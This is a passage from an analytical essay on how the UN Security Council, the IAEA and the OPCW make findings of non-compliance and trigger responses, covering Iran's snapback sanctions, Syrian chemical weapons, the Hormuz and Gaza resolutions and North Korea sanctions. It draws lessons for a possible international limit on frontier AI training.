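The Statute sets no deadline for the report to the Security Council. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* notes that the Board can take the last three steps of the procedure, beginning with its formal finding, in sequence or all at once. In June 2025 the Board made only the finding and said it would address the "timing and content" of the report later. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States described reporting as mandatory and listed the meetings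 at which the Board had delayed it to give Iran time. In a June 2026 resolution, the Board still promised only to "stand ready" to address the question (IAEA 2026).

On 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, the Board voted to report Iran. The delay let diplomats threaten Iran with a report, although the four governments admitted that it had not improved Iran's cooperation. It also meant that a majority of the Board could treat "shall report" as optional.

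Iran rejects the finding itself. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), its foreign ministry spokesman denied any non-compliance and said American and Israeli attacks had caused the supposed violations. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, because Israel began bombing the day after the Board adopted it. The finding concerned uranium traces that the agency had investigated for years, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran's objection has more force against the later complaint that it keeps inspectors out of the bombed plants, where it says safe access is impossible. But IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that Iran was also withholding access to all undamaged sites except the Bushehr power reactor.

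The vote to report Iran was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, a clearer result than the year before. China and Russia voted against it and joined Iran in stating that it "lacks a legal basis". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore describes Council action as unlikely. In 2006, under the same procedure, China and Russia supported the referral, and the Council went on to adopt a series of sanctions resolutions. A board that votes by majority can make a finding despite the objections of great powers, but it cannot make them act on the finding.

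### One participant's complaint starts a clock

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015), which also provided for the end of six earlier resolutions against Iran.

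If Iran cheated, an ordinary proposal to restore the sanctions could meet a Russian or Chinese veto. The drafters avoided this by changing the question on which the Council would vote. Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution set out the procedure, known as *snapback*:

1. A "JCPOA participant State" notifies the Council of an issue that it *believes* to be significant non-performance of commitments under the deal.
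2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a draft resolution that would *continue* the relief from sanctions. If no member has submitted a draft after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. The draft needs nine votes and no veto, like any other decision of substance.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.

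This creates a *reverse veto*, in which a permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the continuation of relief. Britain or France could file the complaint and then, acting alone, veto the only resolution that would keep the sanctions from returning.

The complaining state needs only to believe that a violation occurred, and no body has to determine whether it did. The Council said only that it intended to take into account the views of the states involved and any opinion from an advisory board. A permanent member that was still a participant could therefore restore the sanctions with a mistaken or dishonest complaint.

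The JCPOA itself contained a slower procedure. Sedehi's *UN Sanctions on Iran* describes the steps in paragraph 36 of the agreement. A complaint goes first to a Joint Commission of the participants, which has 15 days, and then to their foreign ministers for another 15. If they cannot settle it, an advisory board has 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, and the Commission has five more to consider it. The complaining state may treat the matter as grounds for notifying the Security Council only after these steps. Paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231 does not mention them as a condition, but the JCPOA is annexed to the resolution.

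#### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA in May 2018. In 2020 his administration wanted to keep a UN embargo on conventional arms sales to and from Iran, which was due to end that October. *Behind the Snapback Debate at the UN* (Gowan, Pradhan and Rafati, 2020) recounts what followed. On 14 August the Security Council rejected an American draft to extend the embargo indefinitely. The United States and the Dominican Republic voted for it, China and Russia voted against, and eleven members abstained. On 20 August Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran.

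The administration argued that Resolution 2231 lists the United States by name as a participant, and that withdrawing from the deal had not changed this. In *What You Should Know about "Snapback"*, the former American diplomats Pickering and Luers (2020) replied that the White House had announced in 2018 that it was ending American "participation", and that National Security Advisor John Bolton had said the government was not using Resolution 2231 "because we're out of the deal". They also objected that the United States had skipped the JCPOA's dispute procedure.

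The American reading has some support because the resolution names the United States. But that reading would let a government leave an agreement, break its terms and still use a remedy reserved for members. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, rejected it in writing.

Only the United States considered the countdown to have started. American diplomats asked Indonesia and Niger, which held the Council's presidency in August and September, to submit the draft that paragraph 11 requires so that the United States could veto it, but neither did. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Council's members "need to interpret their own resolution". Gowan and colleagues note that the International Court of Justice might have ruled on the question, but there was little sign that the Council would ask it to, and nobody else in the UN system could. The Trump administration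 declared in September that the sanctions had returned, but most states ignored the declaration. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

#### The European complaint of 2025

Britain, France and Germany (the E3), which had never left the deal, notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was in significant non-performance. They cited a uranium stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms, over 40 times the agreed limit, and Iran's restrictions on inspectors. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025) adds that they had offered to postpone the resolution's expiry, due on 18 October, if Iran restored access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The right to restore sanctions would end when the resolution expired.

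This time the procedure went ahead. South Korea, then president of the Council, submitted the required draft, and the Council voted on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later, a Chinese and Russian draft to extend the deal by six months failed by the same count. According to the E3 and most other Council members, the sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, which was the evening of 27 September in New York.

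The draft received only four of the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to use the reverse veto. The choice of default mattered more. China and Russia could have vetoed new sanctions under the ordinary rule, even with nine votes in favour, but Resolution 2231 required them to win nine votes of their own and avoid a Western veto.

China, Russia and Iran declared the complaint void. They argued first that the E3 had acted in bad faith by going ahead even though Iran had signed a new agreement on inspections in Cairo on 9 September. But Security Council Report notes that the agreement set Iran no deadlines and that nobody could have verified its implementation before the 30 days ran out.

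They also said the E3 had not exhausted the JCPOA's dispute procedure. The E3 had invoked it in 2020, but the Joint Commission never met on the complaint and the later steps never took place. The E3 had earlier made the same argument against Iran, when Iran cut back its own commitments after the American withdrawal. Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, answered that a notification by a participant was "all that is required" (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Paragraph 11 supports her. Paragraph 37 of the JCPOA gives the other side some support, since it calls for the complaint to describe the "good-faith efforts" the state made to exhaust the procedure. But a state can describe its efforts without proving that every step took place, so the British reading seems better.

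Finally, China, Russia and Iran argued that the E3 had themselves broken the deal by failing to make sanctions relief usable, and so could not claim rights under it. In support, they quoted the World Court's Namibia opinion, which held that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. Sedehi observes that the Court has generally been cautious about such "clean hands" arguments. In the Namibia case, moreover, the UN General Assembly had already declared that South Africa had failed in its duties. No body had made such a finding against the E3, so China, Russia and Iran were making it themselves.

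Resolution 2231 removed the veto over the return of sanctions, but governments then disputed who had the right to complain. In 2020 they argued over whether a state that had left the deal was still a participant, and in 2025 over whether a participant could lose its rights through its own conduct or by skipping a procedural step. The drafters had named no one to decide either question. This did little harm in 2020, when nearly all Council members agreed on the answer, but in 2025 they split, with two permanent members on the losing side.

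Darya Dolzikova thinks the E3 were fully within their rights, according to *Snapback*, her commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. As far as she can tell, permanent members had never before refused outright to accept the outcome of a Council vote. Russia would describe its conduct differently, since it took part in the September vote while stating that its presence did not mean it recognised the complaint as valid.

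#### Where the dispute stands in 2026

China and Russia maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it. Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown* (2025) quotes China's envoy as saying that the Council had "ceased its considerations" of Iran's nuclear programme. Britain and the United States insist that the sanctions bind every UN member.

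China and Russia can no longer vote down the sanctions on Iran, but they can stop the UN from supervising them. The Council's sanctions committee works by consensus. A decision the chair proposes takes effect if no member objects within ten days, and even a meeting's agenda needs every member's agreement. In September 2026 the committee still had no chair. China and Russia had also rejected all eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to investigate violations, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

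Under the Security Council's voting rules, the same vote count has led to different outcomes on Iran. In March 2026, over Chinese and Russian objections, members voted 11 to 2 to hold a meeting on the sanctions, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, as the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* records. The veto did not apply because the vote was procedural. On 17 September, a proposal to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year received the same count, with the same two abstentions, but failed because the two negative votes were vetoes. On 27 October members again voted 11 to 2 to adopt their agenda, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). They then heard Grossi say that his agency still could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, as Arab News' *No sign Iran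 is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports.

The United States now wants a panel outside the Council to monitor sanctions on Iran. Its ambassador told the General Assembly on 1 October that the panel would be "independent" and multilateral (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). He also accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions a possible model, the team that governments set up after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. Such a panel could publish evidence, but China and Russia would have little reason to accept it as neutral.

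Sedehi expects states willing to enforce the UN sanctions to cite them, hesitant states to use the dispute as a reason to do nothing, and violations to go unaddressed. Dolzikova also expects other states to follow China and Russia in ignoring the sanctions. She adds that most of the economic pressure on Iran comes from American sanctions, so the separate effect of the UN sanctions is hard to measure.

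Snapback made it easy to restore a fixed set of measures and very hard to stop a determined complainant. The response also could not be matched to the seriousness of the breach, because all six resolutions returned together. If a treaty on frontier training gave every participant the right to trigger snapback, a government could use it against a rival's lawful training run. If the treaty made the complainant prove its case first, the parties would again have to agree on who would judge the proof.

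### A body without a veto takes over the finding

In Syria, the dispute was over who had used chemical weapons. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, but they had no mandate to name the attacker. The United States threatened air strikes against President Bashar al-Assad's government, then agreed with Russia on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

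The Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously in Resolution 2118 on 27 September 2013. In paragraph 21 it decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria failed to comply or if anyone in the country used chemical weapons. This was firmer than the warning of "serious consequences" to Iraq in 2002, because the Council said it would impose measures and named the part of the Charter it would use. But it did not specify the measures or who would determine that the condition had been met. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the Council that the text allowed no automatic use of coercion. In practice the Council would have needed another resolution to impose measures, and any permanent member could have vetoed it.

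The disarmament was a partial success. By mid-2014 Syria had handed over the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared, but chlorine attacks continued and inspectors came to doubt that the declaration had been complete. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used in a given attack, but the mission had no power to identify who had used them.

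The Council filled this gap in August 2015. In Resolution 2235 it unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW with a one-year mandate to identify those responsible. In 2016 the team blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard gas. These findings seemed to meet the condition in paragraph 21. In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions on Syria, and nine members voted in favour. Russia and China vetoed the draft, and Russia dismissed the evidence as unconvincing.

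On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The next day the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, told the UN Security Council that states sometimes have to act on their own when the UN fails to act together. On 7 April the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat air base, where it said the attack had been launched. The Joint Investigative Mechanism also blamed the Syrian government, but only on 26 October, more than six months after the American strike.

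By then Russia had already vetoed one extension of the team's mandate, on 24 October. It vetoed two more in mid-November, including a Japanese proposal for just 30 days, and the team ceased to exist. Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had collected no samples of their own at the air base. Both points were true, though the investigators had stayed away from Khan Shaykhun largely because travelling there was dangerous. These gaps were reasons to treat the conclusion with care, but an extension would have given the team time to investigate further.

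In April 2018 another attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. Three days later the Council considered rival plans for a new investigation. The American draft would have let independent investigators name the attackers, while the Russian draft would have had them report to the Council, which would then decide who was responsible. Russia vetoed the American draft, and its own received only six votes. Both governments wanted an investigation, but Russia wanted the decision about responsibility to stay with the Council, where it had a veto.

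The United States, Britain and France attacked three Syrian sites on 14 April, before OPCW inspectors had reached Douma. The Security Council had not authorised force. Britain claimed a right to use force to relieve extreme humanitarian distress, a right most states do not recognise. France cited Syria's violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 2118, but the resolution did not authorise individual states to attack. A Russian draft resolution condemning the strikes failed, with three votes for and eight against, but its failure did not make the strikes lawful.

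#### The vote in The Hague

Britain then asked for a special session of all the OPCW's member states, where no country has a veto and substantive decisions need two-thirds of those present and voting. On 27 June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's staff identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. Russia objected that the Convention gave the OPCW no such power and that the decision intruded on the Security Council's authority. Supporters answered that the member states are responsible for overseeing compliance with the Convention, and that naming a perpetrator is a finding of fact that leaves the Council free to choose its response.

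The supporters' argument seems partly sound, since nothing in the decision imposed sanctions or authorised force. But naming a government as the perpetrator comes very close to declaring a breach, because the Convention bans every use of chemical weapons. Under a compute limit, establishing the facts would be further from establishing a breach, because investigators might agree on every job that ran in a data centre and still dispute whether two of them counted as one training run.

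The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia could not prevent the finding or the suspension.

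Syria's loss of its vote in the OPCW was a mild penalty for gassing civilians. The OPCW can recommend collective measures to its members and refer grave cases to the Security Council, but it cannot order sanctions. The Security Council never imposed the measures it had promised in paragraph 21 of Resolution 2118, and Assad remained in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

The findings also came slowly. Three years passed between the Ltamenah attacks and the report on them, partly because Russia had ended the earlier investigation. A frontier training run might take 100 days. An investigation at that pace would identify a violator long after the training run had ended, and perhaps after the violator had copied the model elsewhere.

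The facts were still disputed after responsibility for the finding moved to The Hague. Two former OPCW inspectors challenged the Fact-Finding Mission's conclusion that chlorine had probably been used at Douma, and Russia and Syria took up their criticism. The Investigation and Identification Team re-examined the attack and considered the rival explanations. In January 2023, almost five years after Britain, France and the United States bombed Syria in response to the attack, the team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine, killing 43 people whom it could name.

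## Layered mandates and the choice of response

In Syria's case, governments separated finding responsibility from choosing a response only after a series of vetoes. Drafters can plan this separation from the start by writing a *layered mandate*, which makes monitoring, determination and response separate steps, each with its own decision-maker and voting rule.

A layered mandate has to specify, for each layer, who acts, by what majority and within what time, what happens if no decision is made, and when the layer expires. In the dispute over the two training jobs, a mandate might give inspectors 14 days to report whether the jobs had exchanged data, and a board another 30 days to decide by a two-thirds vote whether they were a single run. A ban on chip deliveries could then take effect automatically or require an order from the Security Council.

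The default outcome when a body fails to decide can matter more than the size of the majority it requires. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a surprise inspection on another member's territory. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and by a vote of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. If the drafters had required 31 votes to approve an inspection, any 11 members could have blocked one by not voting. No member demanded such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rule would work in a real dispute.

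An expiry date also determines which side needs a new resolution. If a layer lapses on a fixed date, its supporters need one to keep it, and any permanent member can veto that, whereas opponents need one to end a layer with no end date. The UN's peacekeepers, in Lebanon since 1978, lose their mandate on 31 December 2026 unless the Council adopts a new text, even if most of its members want the mission to stay. The United States opposes an extension. The National's *France proposes plan to keep peacekeepers in Lebanon* (2026) describes a French draft intended to overcome this opposition. The troops would withdraw in stages, with the formal winding-up of the mission starting by the end of 2027, and would keep monitoring the demilitarised zone in the south as they left. A diplomat told the newspaper that the draft respected two American red lines, no extension and no cost.

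### The Strait of Hormuz drafts

A few words can change what the response layer permits. In spring 2026, diplomats repeatedly rewrote such wording in negotiations over the Strait of Hormuz, the channel between Iran and Oman that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran had responded by attacking merchant ships and, reportedly, laying mines. On 11 March the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks by 13 votes to 0, with China and Russia abstaining.

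Bahrain, an elected member of the Council, then proposed a resolution to let navies reopen the strait. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) follows the text from 21 March through six revisions.

| Draft | Key words | Area | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Authorises "all necessary means" | In and around the strait, including territorial waters | Until the Council decides otherwise |
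| 2 April | Authorises "all defensive means necessary" | The strait and adjacent waters | "At least six months" |
| 6 April | "Strongly encourages" defensive efforts | The strait | None stated |

The Jerusalem Post obtained the first draft and quotes its force clause in full. Any state, alone or in a naval partnership, could have acted to "repress, neutralize, and deter" attempts to obstruct shipping if it notified the Council in advance. States would also have had to report on their actions every quarter. A navy could have cleared mines inside Iranian waters and sunk patrol boats before they reached a tanker. It is less clear whether it could have bombed missile batteries on the coast, because "in and around" the strait does not obviously exclude the shore.

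Nobody would have had to establish each Iranian violation. Every navy would have judged for itself what counted as an attempt to obstruct, including the US Navy, which was already at war with Iran. The authorisation to use force would also have been hard to end. It would have lasted until the Council decided otherwise, so the United States, Britain or France could have used the reverse veto to block its termination.

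Council members objected to the draft's reference to Chapter VII, the force it authorised, its geographical reach and its open-ended duration. Bahrain first deleted the reference to Chapter VII but kept the authorisation and the finding of a threat to the peace. China and Russia replied that this did not address their concerns. Legally, they seem to have been right, because the words that permit force are "authorises" and "all necessary means", and the Council can use them without naming the chapter.

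France wanted to limit any force to defence, and Bahrain eventually adopted France's phrase "all defensive means necessary". A warship escorting tankers could then have shot down missiles and sunk boats attacking the convoy, whatever flags the tankers flew. This would have added to existing law. Without the Council's permission, a navy that uses force to protect another country's merchant ship generally has to rely on collective self-defence, which the International Court of Justice has held requires a request from the victim state. But the draft did not define "defensive", so a government could still have argued that destroying a launcher on land was defence.

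According to the Associated Press, the authorisation in the same draft was to run "for a period of at least six months", which sets a minimum but no maximum. Britain had apparently asked for a time limit, but a government that wanted to keep using force in the seventh month could have cited the clause in support.

Bahrain removed the authorisation from the final version. The Council would have "strongly encouraged" states to coordinate defensive efforts, including escorts for merchant ships. Encouragement gives no legal permission, so a navy would have had the same right to defend itself after the vote as before.

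On 7 April eleven members voted for this draft, China and Russia voted against it, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained. The sponsors had weakened the text hoping that China and Russia would abstain, according to Lederer and Amiri (2026), *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*. China and Russia argued that states could still read it as legitimising force without clear limits. Iran's ambassador warned of an "abusive interpretation" (AFP, *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

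The final text, in Jewish Virtual Library's *Gulf-led Security Council Resolution on the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), gives their fear some support. The Council would still have determined that Iran's actions threatened international peace, the finding that normally precedes an authorisation. It would have encouraged states to "deter" attempts to close the strait, without specifying how. Paragraph 4 provides that the resolution does not affect states' rights "with respect to any other situation". Almost the same clause appears in Resolution 1816 of 2008, where it restricts an authorisation to use "all necessary means" against pirates in Somali waters. A text that authorises nothing does not need such a restriction, so a determined lawyer could have argued that the Council must have meant to change states' rights in the strait itself.

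It would have been a poor argument, because Bahrain had removed the word "authorise" to win votes, and a court that examined the negotiations, as the International Court of Justice did in its Namibia opinion, would give that a lot of weight. But no court was likely to hear the case, and Britain had gone to war in 2003 on a reading that its own Attorney General thought a court might reject. China and Russia also objected that the draft blamed Iran alone and ignored the attacks that had started the war, and no change to the force clause could have met that objection.

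The veto did not restrain the United States. Its ambassador, Mike Waltz, said immediately afterwards that his country could still act in self-defence and in defence of its allies. By late October the Americans were escorting ships on their own, while a British and French mission waited for the fighting to stop, according to Gulf News' *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz*.

In May the United States and Bahrain had tried a text with more layers, described in MarineLink's *US, Bahrain Support UN-Backed Resolution for Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Under Chapter VII, the Council would demand that Iran stop its attacks and disclose where it had laid mines. The UN Secretary-General would report within 30 days on whether Iran had complied. If it had not, the Council would meet again to consider further steps, possibly sanctions. The draft set a deadline for monitoring but left the response to a new vote, which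 China or Russia could veto. In September France began work with the United States on another draft, which would set up an international mission in the strait (Irish, 2026, *France mulls new UN Security Council resolution on Hormuz, diplomats say*).

### Force and discretion in Gaza

Five months before the Hormuz vote, the UN Security Council had accepted a much broader text, *Resolution 2803* (2025). The resolution endorsed President Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza and welcomed a new body, the Board of Peace, to run the territory for a transitional period. It also authorised states working with the Board to create an International Stabilization Force and "to use all necessary measures to carry out its mandate".

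The resolution does not mention Chapter VII, but its finding that the situation in Gaza "threatens the regional peace" is close to the language of Article 39. The omission of Chapter VII probably makes little difference to the force's powers, because the authorisation is explicit.

The Board of Peace, which Trump chairs under the plan, makes most of the choices that a layered mandate would divide up. The force's command must be acceptable to the Board, and the force works under the Board's "strategic guidance". The force's tasks include demilitarising Gaza, protecting civilians and helping to secure the borders. Paragraph 7 adds any "additional tasks as may be necessary" to support the plan. A similarly open clause covers the Board's civil administration.

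The resolution is also vague about who decides whether its conditions have been met. The Board governs until the Palestinian Authority has "satisfactorily completed" its reforms, but the Council did not specify who judges this. Israel is to withdraw according to milestones agreed between its army, the force, the plan's guarantors and the United States. It may keep troops along a perimeter until Gaza is "properly secure" from any renewed terrorist threat, but the resolution assigns nobody to decide when that is. Israel could therefore insist that the threat persists, and its critics could not cite any body's decision to the contrary.

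The Council kept two controls. The authorisation ends on 31 December 2027 unless members renew it, and the Council asked the Board for a written report every six months. The Council can also act before the end date, but the United States could veto any attempt to narrow the Board's powers. The end date favours the sceptics, because China or Russia could veto a renewal.

Thirteen members voted for the resolution, and China and Russia abstained. China complained that the text left out the structure and membership of the bodies it empowered. Russia said the Council was handing control of Gaza to a Board and a force whose workings it knew almost nothing about. In a rival draft, Russia had asked the Secretary-General for options for a force and had not mentioned the Board. Waltz acknowledged "concerns over mandates" before the vote but told members that this was not the time for "endless debate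 and lawyering", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *10046th meeting* (2025). Guyana, which voted in favour, said that throughout the negotiations it had sought clarity on the Palestinian Authority's role.

Critics outside the Council raised similar problems. The Center for Israel Education describes a force of unknown size from unspecified countries, without a clear mandate on whether to engage, arrest or disarm Hamas. This criticism is partly unfair because paragraph 7 covers the permanent decommissioning of armed groups' weapons, but the paragraph does not settle whether troops must fight Hamas if it refuses to disarm. A government contributing soldiers could reasonably read it as permitting them to fight but not requiring it. Middle East Eye's *Full text of the US resolution for Gaza* objects to the control given to Trump and to the vague promise of a possible path to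 Palestinian statehood.

China and Russia let this text pass but vetoed the much weaker Hormuz draft, so the breadth of the mandate did not decide their votes. Regional consent probably explains more of the difference. Algeria, which negotiated for the Arab states, told the Council that it had voted in favour after Arab and Muslim countries endorsed the draft and the Palestinian Authority welcomed it. A Chinese or Russian veto would have meant overruling them. The Gulf states also supported the Hormuz draft, but it targeted Iran, which had close ties to both China and Russia.

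### Sanctions on North Korea

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which required North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and missile programmes and imposed the first of many sanctions. The Council acted under Chapter VII but specified Article 41, which covers only measures short of force. Under paragraph 16, any additional measures would require further decisions. The Council repeated this language in 2009, after a second test. Governments later argued about many parts of these resolutions, but they did not argue about whether the Council had already authorised a war, as they had over Iraq.

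The Council built the rest of the regime from several layers with different defaults.

| Layer | Who decides | Voting rule | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert monitoring | Security Council, by renewing the panel each year | Nine votes and no veto | The panel ends |
| Supervision of sanctions | Committee of all 15 Council members | Consensus | The committee takes no action |
| Lifting existing sanctions | Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | The sanctions continue |
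| Adding sanctions | Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | No new sanctions |

The sanctions committee keeps the lists of people, companies and ships under sanctions and grants exemptions. In 2009 the Council added a panel of seven experts, later eight, to investigate violations and report on them. The panel could trace a tanker or a bank transfer and recommend names for the lists, but only the committee could add them.

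In September 2017 the United States tried to add authority to use force at sea. Its draft would have let states use "all necessary measures" to stop and search ships that the committee had named. China and Russia opposed this, and in Resolution 2375 the Council instead called upon states to inspect suspicious ships on the high seas with the consent of the country whose flag they flew. The vote was unanimous, so the weaker wording secured agreement, which it failed to do over Hormuz.

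That November North Korea launched a missile that appeared able to reach the mainland United States. The Council responded in December by adopting Resolution 2397, again unanimously. The resolution capped crude oil deliveries at 4 million barrels a year and refined petroleum products at 500,000 barrels.

The cap on refined products had an automatic stop. Suppliers had to report their deliveries every 30 days, and when the reported total reached 95 per cent of the cap, the committee's secretary had to tell all states to stop deliveries immediately. No vote was needed. In 2018 and 2019 the United States told the committee that North Korea had already exceeded the cap through unreported transfers of fuel between ships at sea, and asked it to announce that the limit had been reached. Russia and China asked for more evidence and held up the request. The stop was automatic only for deliveries that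 suppliers reported, and counting the smuggled fuel required consensus. A limit on training compute would have the same weakness if inspectors had to rely on governments' declarations about their own data centres.

The Council only promised to respond to future weapons tests. In paragraph 28 of Resolution 2397, it decided that if North Korea carried out another nuclear test or launched another intercontinental missile, the Council "will take action to restrict further" the country's petroleum imports. It set no new limit or deadline, and no default measure would apply if members failed to agree.

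North Korea launched an intercontinental missile on 24 March 2022 and announced the launch itself. The United States proposed cutting the cap on crude oil to 3 million barrels and the cap on refined products to 375,000. On 26 May thirteen Council members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft, arguing that more sanctions would not bring North Korea back to negotiations and would hurt its people. It was the first time either had vetoed sanctions on North Korea, and it came after the Council had promised to act and the condition for acting had plainly been met.

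The Council could have written the new limit into Resolution 2397, to take effect 30 days after a launch unless members decided otherwise. The United States could then have vetoed any attempt to block the cut. The risk of a false alarm would have been fairly small, because radar can track a long-range missile and seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion. Some disputes would have remained, since paragraph 28 also covers launches "contributing to the development" of such missiles, and a satellite launch might qualify. But China and Russia might well have rejected an automatic cut in 2017, and a promise without details was probably the most they would accept.

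On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, which closed at the end of April. Thirteen Security Council members had voted for renewal and China had abstained. The panel had been looking into reports that Russia was acquiring North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, so the veto ended an investigation of Russia's own conduct. Russia justified the veto by saying that the panel was no longer useful, and it had wanted the Council to review the sanctions every year and let them expire unless members renewed them.

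That change would have given Russia a veto over the sanctions as well. The sanctions have no end date, so they still bind every UN member, and the United States, Britain or France can veto any attempt to lift them. Russia could end the monitoring because only the monitoring needed yearly renewal.

Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can publish evidence without Russia's approval, but it has no UN mandate and all its members favour the sanctions, so Russia and China can dismiss its findings more easily.

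Opponents can also weaken a panel before it expires, as China and Russia did by rejecting every candidate for the Iran panel. When they later vetoed its renewal, the American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said that expert appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic had also been delayed or refused, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). A mandate could also include a default for appointments, such as letting the Secretary-General's candidates take office after 30 days unless nine members objected.

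### A fresh vote or an automatic step

If a response needs a new vote, an accuser has to persuade other governments before it can begin. This guards against misuse, but it also lets a violator's allies block the response. An automatic step works even when the Council is deadlocked, but it can punish a state that did nothing wrong.

Suppose states make ten complaints, of which eight are justified. If the response is automatic, two innocent states suffer it. If it needs a vote and vetoes block half of the justified cases, four violators escape it, assuming that the voters never act against an innocent state. Which result is worse depends on the response, because two unnecessary inspections would do little harm, while two mistaken air strikes could each start a war.

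The 2022 vote on North Korea is the clearest argument for an automatic step. The Council didn't need a debate to establish that a missile had been launched, and the proposed response was a moderate cut in fuel that it could later reverse, so the vote added very little protection against error. The vote did let members consider whether more sanctions would work, which was the point China and Russia pressed, but the Council had already answered that question when it decided that it "will take action".

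The first Hormuz draft is a better argument for requiring votes. It would have given a government that was already bombing Iran a licence to use force, with no end date and that government's own officers judging each incident. But Iran did attack merchant ships, and the failure to agree left crews and oil importers without the protection the Gulf states had asked for. The final draft would have permitted so little that its defeat prevented hardly any misuse.

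Resolution 2803 fits the trade-off less well. The Council voted on it, and any permanent member could have vetoed it. But members approved wide powers before they knew who would command the force or what additional tasks it would take on, so their vote gave them little control over the force's later conduct. A vote is a strong safeguard only if it covers most of the important choices, which for an authorisation of force would include the target, area, purpose and end date.

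A permanent member can still obstruct an automatic step. It can block the clause from entering the mandate. If that fails, it may still be able to dispute whether the trigger occurred, as Russia and China did with the fuel cap. It can also refuse to carry out the response, as both have done with the sanctions that snapback restored on Iran. An automatic step is therefore most useful where the trigger is easy to observe and the states that favour the response can carry it out themselves.

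Drafters can set different rules for each layer. Inspections and modest, reversible sanctions are good candidates for automatic steps, while force should require a new vote and a firm expiry date. The Council has sometimes done nearly the opposite, giving the 1990 authorisation of force against Iraq no end date while making the North Korea expert panel depend on a new vote every year. A reasonable objection to permanent monitoring is that a state that has complied for years should have some prospect of release. The Council could allow for this by letting a panel last exactly as long as the sanctions it monitors.

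## Whether the Security Council could restrict frontier training

The Security Council usually finds a threat to the peace in the conduct of a particular country, as it did with Iraq and North Korea. A limit on frontier training would have to bind every country, including those that had done nothing wrong. The Council would therefore have to treat the training itself, or what it might produce, as the threat under Article 39 of the UN Charter.

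The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace". In the Tadić case of 1995, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called it more of a political concept than a legal one, but added that the Council must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. No court routinely reviews the Council's findings, so the Council's past practice is the best guide to what it can call a threat.

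### Threats that no single state had caused

The Council has several times found a threat in a general danger. Three of its resolutions are the closest precedents for AI.

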